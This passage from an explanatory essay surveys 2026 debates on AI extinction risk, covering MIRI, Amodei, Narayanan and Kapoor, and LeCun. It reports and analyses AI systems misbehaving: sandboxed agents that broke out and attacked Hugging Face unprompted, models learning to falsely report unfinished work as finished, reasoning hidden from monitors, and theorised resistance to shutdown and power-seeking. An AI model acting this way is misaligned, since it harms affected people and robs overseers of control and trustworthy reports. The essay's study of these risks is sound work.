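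Next, MIRI argues that any AI system able to finish long, difficult tasks will be persistent about reaching its goals. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about chess, but when an opponent blocks its plan, it keeps looking for a way to win. A capable system with the goal of getting a ball up a hill would treat a person in its path as an obstacle, like a wall. Switching the system off or retraining it would also get in the way of the goal. More money, computers and influence would help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*.

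This matters, MIRI thinks, because developers can't choose the goal. They "grow" AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part. They can reward good behaviour, but they have no method for putting a particular goal inside a system or checking that it is there. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for having surviving offspring and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar stand-ins for what developers wanted, which work until the system becomes clever enough to find other ways of satisfying them. Developers normally fix such problems by trial and error, but they might not get another try after the first serious error with a superintelligent system.

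MIRI's version of this view is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods, so it doesn't depend on a date. MIRI wouldn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the MIRI researchers who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, express this uncertainty more strongly in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, where they say that nobody knows the date and that people have to act anyway.

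The step from having a goal to seeking power has attracted a lot of criticism. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the idea has been defined so vaguely that it may not predict anything, and that its most sensible reading describes real AI systems poorly. The idea also belongs to a family of sweeping predictions made before there was anything to observe, most of which have turned out wrong. Arepo, who is not an expert in the field, has a good point that a multi-step argument from first principles is a shaky basis for confidence above 90%. The criticism does less damage to Amodei's version, which starts from something agents actually did and doesn't need a general law about goals.

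Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that AI systems may end up with motivations quite unlike ours but denies that this has to be deadly, because they only need to follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. A bill-paying agent with a bizarre attitude to money does no harm if it pays the bills properly in every situation it meets. Carlsmith hopes to use AI systems of this kind to help make the next generation safe. That seems right for systems whose working conditions developers can reproduce in tests, but it is less convincing for a superintelligent system, which might one day reach a position where nobody could stop it. Testers can't safely create that situation in advance, and it's the one that worries Irving and MIRI most.

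The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks alignment is solvable, but Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The group doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research. America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years needed, so the group concludes that the slowdown probably has to be international.

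Amodei is more optimistic about the value of extra time, and thinks that even another year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The two positions are closer than they look, because cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 5% would reduce it greatly, but few people would call a 5% risk of extinction very small. The two sides do disagree about how hard the remaining research is.

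Lifland also gives a reason to think that modest measures won't delay AI for long enough. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. In the AI Futures Project's model, applying this rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how quickly AI speeds up research. If those assumptions are roughly right, the rule would provide only a few of the extra months needed, since the group thinks safety needs years.

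### When AI systems do the research

Recursive self-improvement is a form of delegation, and AI companies delegate more to AI than most of their customers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. People no longer need to supply the method, only the goal. Anthropic also had agents run an entire research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

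As companies hand over more of this work, it becomes harder to take back. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for researchers who need technical help, since agents now solve many of those problems. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody can check that much work line by line in a month, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

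People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to release a system. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and agents do little of the high-level planning. Lifland quotes Amodei, who says that AI can't yet build its own successor without people but may soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it.

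A flaw could pass from one AI system to the next well before that, because AI systems already help train their successors. Pachocki explains that when a company trains a model to behave well, another AI system usually judges whether the model's actions fit the company's rules, and training rewards the model accordingly. Suppose the judge is slightly too generous to agents that report a job as finished. The new model learns to report unfinished jobs as finished. Later the company uses the new model as a judge, and it is even more generous. At Anthropic, Claude also reviews code that Claude wrote, so if the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot, both can miss a bug. These failures can happen without any system intending harm. A misaligned system might also deliberately shape its successor, which would be more alarming, but it would have to be skilled enough to hide this from its developers.

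Whether flaws build up or die out depends on how many of them people and automated checks catch. As a rough model, suppose that each flaw in an AI system leads to *a* flaws in its successor, and that checks find and fix a share *d* of those. The number of flaws then changes in each generation by a factor of

r = a × (1 − d).

As an invented example, suppose each flaw leads to two in the next generation. If checks catch 60% of them, r is 0.8, and 100 flaws shrink to about 33 after five generations. If checks catch 40%, r is 1.2, and 100 flaws grow to about 249. A drop in the catch rate from a bit above half to a bit below is therefore enough to turn decline into growth. Faster research makes such a drop more likely if it leaves people less time to check each generation. The example leaves out that real flaws differ enormously in how much they matter and that new ones also appear for other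 reasons.

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that companies are delegating their research, but they don't measure how often flaws carry over. Delegation could also raise d. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, all of which human engineers had missed. Pachocki wants OpenAI's automated researcher to work on alignment first, for much the same reason. So the mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown whether the factor is above or below 1.

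### Does misalignment stay level as capability rises?

Amodei's warning imagines a swarm that is more capable but has a "similar level" of misalignment. The assumption that misalignment would stay similar is the weakest step in the argument. Developers work on reducing misalignment while they increase capability, and after July they had strong reason to work harder on it. If they improve models' behavior as quickly as their capability, the 2027 swarm may not attack anything.

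There is some evidence that models are getting better behaved. Pachocki says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to methods the company had long been developing. But Pachocki also warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of intelligence, and explains why the two main training methods are fragile.

One alignment method is to reward good behaviour during training. It works well on average, but it depends on training having covered the right situations. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits that their training should also have taught them. The other method is to start from a model that has learned decent values from its training text, or from texts that developers wrote to teach them. Intensive training on difficult goals can weaken these values, because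 the model learns to adapt good-sounding thoughts to whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. If so, training that raises capability can also worsen misalignment, and "similar level" would be too optimistic.

Amodei's fear can be reasonable even if misalignment declines. The expected damage can rise while failures become rarer, because each failure does more harm, as when more reliable agents get access to live databases. For the danger to shrink, misalignment has to fall faster than the potential damage grows, or something else has to limit the damage. Better defences could limit it, since even a botnet run by badly misaligned agents can't take over computers that it can't break into. Pachocki sees a narrow window in which the best models can help to secure critical systems before attackers get models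 as good.

It is also getting harder to tell whether misalignment is falling. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which developers have to supervise, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. A drop in visible bad behaviour could therefore mean that models are behaving better, or that less of what they do is visible.

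A year without serious incidents would still be good news to Amodei, but it wouldn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no clear warning while AI is still weak enough to be safe. They could be right, but their view is very hard to test, because they expect the same calm before a catastrophe that others would expect if there were no danger.

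Amodei's assumption is easier to check. Researchers could rerun the July task on newer, more capable models, in a sealed copy of the original setting, and count how often the models go after targets nobody gave them. If the rate stayed about the same, Amodei's assumption would hold for that kind of task. A sharp drop would count against the warning, unless the models had detected the test.

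## The view that AI is a normal technology and its risks are manageable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades and with people in charge throughout. People who expect disaster within years mostly reason from what AI systems will soon be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters more what people do with those systems.

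Narayanan and Kapoor mean the title of their essay, "AI as Normal Technology", as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They see AI as a tool and think people can keep control of it without a technical breakthrough or drastic laws. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 at 5% could accept their whole forecast, because a median forecast doesn't rule out unlikely outcomes.

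Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduce their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain separates a more capable model from any effect on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. They argue that people can intervene at every step of this chain, and so needn't worry as much about how quickly models become more capable. They regard this as a very weak claim that many readers already accept without noticing.

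People who hold this view say that a "normal" technology can still be harmful and unpredictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody could have predicted just from knowing how they worked. Most observers were surprised when people began using chatbots as companions and when chatbots fed some users' delusions, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people predicted has not happened.

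### From a new model to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into stages that run at different speeds. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns them into products. *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology into everyday use. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law, in which building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt that tool is diffusion.

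A company can finish the first stage in months, but the later stages are slower because someone has to make the product reliable, and firms have to reorganise work around it and satisfy regulators. Where errors could do serious harm, people deliberately go slowly. The essay's example from medicine is a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-records company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand real-world driving only as far as was safe at each step.

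The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks these examples come from unusually careful institutions. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Hospitals didn't have to approve a purchase or train anyone, because a doctor could type in a treatment plan and ask if it had any red flags.

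That is a good reply about the use of AI but a weaker one about the authority people give it, which is what the argument from delegation is about. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides what to prescribe, so she hasn't delegated the decision. Use can spread in a year, while handing over authority takes much longer.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay relied on an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More recent figures still look more like gradual diffusion than a sudden takeover of work. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way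 Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of American employees used AI at work daily in the third quarter of 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

These numbers are evidence against the idea that every firm is about to hand over its operations to agents. But they are a poor measure of risk, because they count users and not what those users allow AI to do. A business that lets an agent administer its servers counts the same as one that uses a chatbot to edit its emails. Adoption across the economy can be slow even while early adopters quickly give agents more authority. Stein found a rapid shift towards action tools among people who had already adopted agents.

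For some harms, adoption by the average firm hardly matters. The AI Futures Project names three groups whose adoption matters most in its forecast: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies come first because they face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and can use a new model before it has any customers. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so diffusion there is far advanced in the one activity that recursive self-improvement depends on. If AI systems begin to drive their own development, three quarters of American businesses could still not be using AI at that point.

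Narayanan and Kapoor gave two answers to this in 2025. First, they expected AI research to be automated gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no jump, but points out that a continuous curve can still rise extremely steeply. Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer is stronger. They argued that even an AI that improves its own design runs into limits outside itself. For example, it can't shorten a drug trial by thinking faster, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

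External limits of this kind slow down an AI system used to cure a disease or run a hospital, but they protect people poorly against an agent that breaks into computers, because it needs nobody's permission and gets feedback in seconds.

Narayanan seems to have become more cautious about self-improvement. The September 2025 guide applied the thesis even to AI that improves its own capabilities. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He added that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. That may well be right, but it concerns only jobs, and Amodei's swarm could do damage without replacing any workers.

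### Capability and power

The April 2025 essay also rejects the usual picture of superintelligence, in which intelligence is a ladder with mice near the bottom, people higher up and AI eventually far above. Narayanan and Kapoor think the concern should be power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, people owe their power mostly to tools and technology, and AI is one more tool that can add to it, so how much power an AI system has depends on what people connect it to. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan, takes its title from this idea.

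Capability and access are two of the four conditions for serious harm, and on this view, a system with capability but no access can't cause such harm. For example, a brilliant system that can only answer questions about chess is no threat to a payment network.

They also doubt that AI will far outdo people at some of the skills that worry others most. They think many areas are too random for anyone to do much better than skilled people already do. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Irving thinks persuasion is one of four skills an AI system would need to kill everyone, so a limit on AI's ability to persuade would matter a great deal.

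The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the ceiling at the human level. In forecasting, good amateurs overtook professional pundits, and teams with simple software then overtook the best individuals. At each stage somebody could have mistaken the current record for the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, cites results from the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models had already passed the median member of the public. Extending the trend would bring them level with the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The essay also cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponent, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. The prediction of a human-level ceiling therefore looks shaky for forecasting. It is still open for persuasion, because changing someone's mind in a debate is much easier than getting them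 to do something that hurts them.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it is reassuring only if people decide what an AI system can access. A system that is capable of hacking can gain access without permission, as the agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept much of this. In 2026 they singled out cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own.

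### Controlling AI without trusting it

People often discuss control as if there were only two options, which are sealing an AI system off from the world and having a person approve everything it does. *AI as Normal Technology* describes many methods in between, one of which is least privilege. Applied to the agent that pays a small firm's bills, the others might look like this:

- *Auditing* tests the system before release and at intervals afterwards. The owner runs the agent on last year's bills and compares the payments.
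- *Monitoring* watches it at work and calls a person when something looks odd, such as a first payment to a new country.
- *Fail-safes* leave things in a safe state when something breaks. If the agent crashes halfway through, the bank cancels the unfinished payments.
- *Circuit breakers* stop everything once a limit is crossed. After $10,000 in a day, no more money leaves the account.
- *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof about what a program can do, for example that the payment software cannot send money to an account outside the approved list.

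Like least privilege, all of these work regardless of why the agent went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to become a growing part of people's work.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less enthusiastic about alignment as a defence, mainly because of misuse. A request for a friendly email from a bank might come from the bank's marketing department or from a fraudster, and the text would be the same. To tell the difference, the model would need a lot of information about the user, and providing it would break the principle of least privilege and create a new target for thieves. Spam filters, browsers that block fake websites and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor still credit alignment with making models less harmful and deterring casual wrongdoers.

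The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is convincing for fraudulent emails but much less so for misalignment, where the user is honest and the system does something nobody asked for. Better controls would help there, but so would better behaviour by the system, because some jobs, such as repairing servers, require risky steps that the controls have to allow.

The AI Futures Project accepts that control is an important part of safety while AI is near human level, but doubts that it will hold against something much more capable. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password is enough against an ordinary criminal but nothing you do to your computer will help against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies know this, so they put a lot of effort into checking whether their own staff are loyal and don't rely on locked doors alone. Alignment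 researchers are trying to do roughly the same thing when they check an AI system's loyalties.

How much this objection matters depends on how far AI systems get ahead of the people and software that supervise them. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected a self-improvement loop to create that gap within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such rapid takeoff, and would presumably add that the supervisors can use AI too.

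### Resilience instead of restriction

Governments try to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, and they might do the same with any AI systems that could help an attacker bring down a power grid. This policy is called *nonproliferation*. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb harm, recover and adapt. They explained why in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products.

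The reply clarifies that the original essay's argument about slow diffusion applies to jobs. Slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator before attacking. The outcome of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society has prepared.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would fail with AI because AI requires no scarce material like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. The main techniques for building AI are public knowledge, and the paper estimates that the models available to everyone trail the best by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer gap would have to license each release and restrict *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, and it would have to tighten these rules as AI improved. If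 someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could suddenly fail, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

The main precedent cited for this view is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The response was to harden software, pay people who reported flaws and release fixes faster, rather than restrict access to computers. Programs that find bugs automatically have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, but they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

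In biology, someone with a dangerous recipe still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, which helps whether or not an AI system wrote the recipe.

Resilience is hard to put into practice, as "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges. Thousands of schools, hospitals, small businesses and public agencies have to act, with money and coordination from a government that is often bad at providing either. The paper describes federal efforts to build resilience as underwhelming. Restricting a few AI companies is much simpler, and the paper recognizes why politicians find it tempting. Because resilience depends on good government everywhere, it is not obviously less demanding than restricting those companies.

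Resilience and holding back models can also work together. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that holding back a model for a while could give defenders time to prepare, and a few months could help a lot if hospitals used them to fix their software. Resilience is an excellent policy for a $200 billion cyberattack, but extinction would leave nobody to recover, so resilience can only help prevent it by stopping smaller failures from growing.

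Narayanan and Kapoor give extinction little weight in policy because they class catastrophic misalignment as a *speculative* risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also consider numerical estimates of AI risk little more than personal judgement, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

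The AI Futures Project compares this attitude with early March 2020, when some people dismissed predictions of a coronavirus pandemic because they still rested on unproven assumptions. The group argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. This seems right. Astronomers, for example, could relax about the asteroid YR4 only because someone had kept measuring it. If the risk from misalignment is speculative in the same sense, that is a reason to research whether it is real, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policymakers to prioritise reducing uncertainty.

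### What changed in September 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and several related incidents tested these ideas. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, taking a position between two communities that had drawn opposite lessons from the incidents.

Most security specialists blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions and saw no new milestone in what the agents had done. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they don't think thirty-year-old security practice will be enough from now on. They consider controlling AI agents an unsolved research problem, which people will manage as agents improve only if they invest enough.

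Most AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment and expected it to get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan share their sense of urgency and credit them with keeping up pressure on the companies, but disagree about how dangerous a rogue agent is in itself. Many safety researchers assume that an agent outside human control could cause any number of disasters. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead identify particular dangers and build defences against each, starting with cyberattacks, then biological and military risks.

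This approach gives defenders specific work they can start now. But someone has to think of the danger first, and the authors' own guide warns that a technology's effects on society are hard to foresee.

For the next round of spending, Kapoor and Narayanan favour control over alignment. They want research into better ways of controlling agents, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools. They also want laws that make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how the companies run themselves. They describe such standards as a way to "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase. Amodei would slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up, while Kapoor and Narayanan mostly want to end the habit of moving fast and breaking things.

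The essay admits three mistakes. The first was to pay too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI. This is a serious concession because the thesis had placed the risk at deployment, after the slow stages of product-building and adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms can't protect anyone from an accident that happens before the product is on sale.

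They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. That weakens the argument that control is achievable with existing methods, since those methods only work if companies use them. It doesn't refute the argument, and they now propose legal liability, the ordinary remedy for careless firms.

Third, they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as hacking. Taylor's worry about systems that are excellent at hacking but have poor judgement is based on the same unevenness.

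They think much of the thesis has held up, especially what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. This is evidence against the fear that the first warning will be a catastrophe. But it is weaker than it looks, because people hear only about incidents that agents failed to hide. The continuity hypothesis predicts that clumsy agents would get caught in 2026, but the public record would look the same if a few skilful ones had also escaped notice.

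### Has the word "normal" stretched too far?

Narayanan and Kapoor now accept many claims about AI that seem at odds with calling it a normal technology. In May 2026, in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they and several colleagues examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. They had several criticisms, including that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google hadn't checked whether the agents had copied existing code. But they still counted the project as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work almost unaided for very long periods on certain kinds of task.

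*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan talked about AI automating a large and growing share of human work. The post argues that such a technology would be highly abnormal, whatever one thought about machine consciousness. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that this is the less important question, since AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention.

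Narayanan and Kapoor reply that critics are reading too much into the label. In the guide they write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but that it wouldn't have signalled an alternative to the superintelligence view. They defend an account of how AI capabilities lead to effects, and leave open how large those effects will be. They also never claimed to foresee what comes after the world they describe, and they compare this limit to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers.

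That is a fair defence of the framework, but it makes the framework less useful for judging how much danger lies ahead. The thesis allows for changes as large as those electricity brought, covers only the period up to an unspecified horizon, and no longer applies if self-improvement brings a discontinuity, so it doesn't rule out very much. The AI Futures Project complains that it could never get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date for what comes after the horizon.

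theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute has shrunk to whether AI will eventually do everything that people can do, only better. That is too quick. An AI system might be able to do everything a surgeon does, and a hospital could still refuse to let it operate. The two sides would then have to argue about who decides what the system may do, how long those people go on refusing, and whether the system could act without asking them.

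## The view that the danger is remote or lies mainly with people

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of very capable AI. Other critics of the September 2026 warnings are equally unworried about extinction, but for different reasons. Some think that today's methods won't produce superintelligence, so loss of control is far off. Others think the main danger is what people do with AI.

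The same people often make both arguments, but either could be right without the other. Even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, armies could use today's models to choose targets. If the technical argument fails and AI becomes more capable, the argument about people gets stronger, because a fraudster or a dictator could do more harm with it.

### Why some researchers think superintelligence is far off

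Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun doesn't worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

LeCun said in Seoul in October that an AI takeover is science fiction because current AI isn't smart enough to control people, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the South Korean outlet iNews24. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, AI only replays knowledge humanity has already built up. He thinks AI that relies on learned information doesn't understand the physical world well enough, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system that can predict what comes next and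 do things it never trained for. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, and thinks this rules out a superhuman system arriving suddenly.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disagrees with the warnings mostly about timing. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that superintelligence isn't here yet, "though presumably true eventually", and that machines aren't trying to take over the world and won't be anytime soon. He also complains that nobody has properly explained how a superintelligent system with a motive would manage to kill every last person. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he adds that AI systems are still unreliable and bad at following instructions, and that some companies have had to rehire people after making extravagant claims about AI.

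Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, objects to one proposed route to superintelligence in an interview with the French newspaper Libération (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He takes Hinton to argue that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then make as many copies as they like, which will grow exponentially more capable by pooling what they learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He may well be right about the brain, but an AI system doesn't have to work like a brain to be dangerous.

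### Testing the claimed limits against late 2026

Mathematical results in autumn 2026 refuted some older versions of the technical argument. In September 2024 Marcus had accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, which led Häggström (2026) to recall that exchange in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. In October OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts,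 each solving a well-known open problem.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mocked the label "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase suggesting that language models only stitch together text they have seen. Claude can't have copied the proof, since nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

LeCun avoids this problem by making an exception for mathematics and software, but the exception is very large. As Häggström points out, AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, and so does breaking into computers. A system good only at these could still do the two things that worry Amodei most. LeCun's claim also looks doubtful outside these fields, given how well language models now forecast events whose outcomes nobody can look up.

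The need for a new kind of system is harder to judge, but it may matter less than LeCun thinks, because none of the four skills on Irving's list (hacking, persuasion, concealment and planning) requires a body. And even if today's methods are limited, today's systems might help researchers find the methods that replace them. Nate Soares made a similar point when someone suggested that the Riemann hypothesis had just been easier than expected. He agreed that it might have been, but thought it was then time to worry that much more efficient ways of building AI are also easier to find than expected. So even if today's methods aren't enough, that is no longer a good reason to conclude that superintelligence is decades away.

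Gradual progress can still surprise almost everyone. Days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when the Riemann hypothesis would be settled was 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

Other limits have held up better. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses how much help Claude had. An exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months, and it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that many people had built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing like this, so Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

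Deep Blue is a poor comparison in one respect, because it could only play chess, while Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. The human guidance matters a lot for whether AI could take over by itself, but much less for misuse or for research inside an AI company, where people are available to provide it.

Marcus's point about checking is the strongest of the technical objections, and Eliezer Yudkowsky partly agrees with it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade but suggests that the process could reach that level. Both men expect AI to do best where answers are easy to check, but they disagree about how much of the danger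 lies in those areas.

AI systems can clearly practise hacking, because they get feedback so quickly. They can practise AI research in part. A computer can score a small training experiment automatically, but full-scale tests are slow and expensive, and Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models alone cost $10 billion to develop. No AI system can practise a war against humanity and see how it turns out, and Marcus thinks people who predict extinction know very little about how wars work. His scepticism is therefore quite persuasive about extinction by 2030 but offers little reassurance about a $200 billion cyberattack.

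His complaint about unreliability is still partly true, since Rabanser and colleagues found that even recent agents behave inconsistently. That may be a reason to think superintelligence is further off, but it doesn't make the agents people use now safe, as the failure of Replit's agent to follow instructions shows.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is more cautious than LeCun or Marcus about what AI can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She wants them to borrow methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. As a warning, she cites a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually picking up unconscious cues from its questioners.

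The story is a good reason to distrust impressive answers to familiar questions, but it doesn't explain away the Riemann proof, because the horse's questioners knew the answers and Alpöge had no proof to give away. A test that exaggerates some abilities may also miss others, including dangerous ones.

### Harm that people do with AI

LeCun blames the break-in at Hugging Face on people. He told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," and said the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. Jordan calls the incident bad engineering, and says chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

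A better sandbox would probably have contained the agents, but the sandbox's weakness doesn't explain why they attacked another company after they got out. OpenAI says no one had told them to target it. LeCun could reply that they were only pursuing their task, but a misaligned system can do that too.

Others are thinking of deliberate harm. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but argues that a fixation on the apocalypse draws attention away from problems that AI already causes. It also suits anyone who opposes the ordinary ways of regulating a disruptive technology. Grossman's examples are grim:

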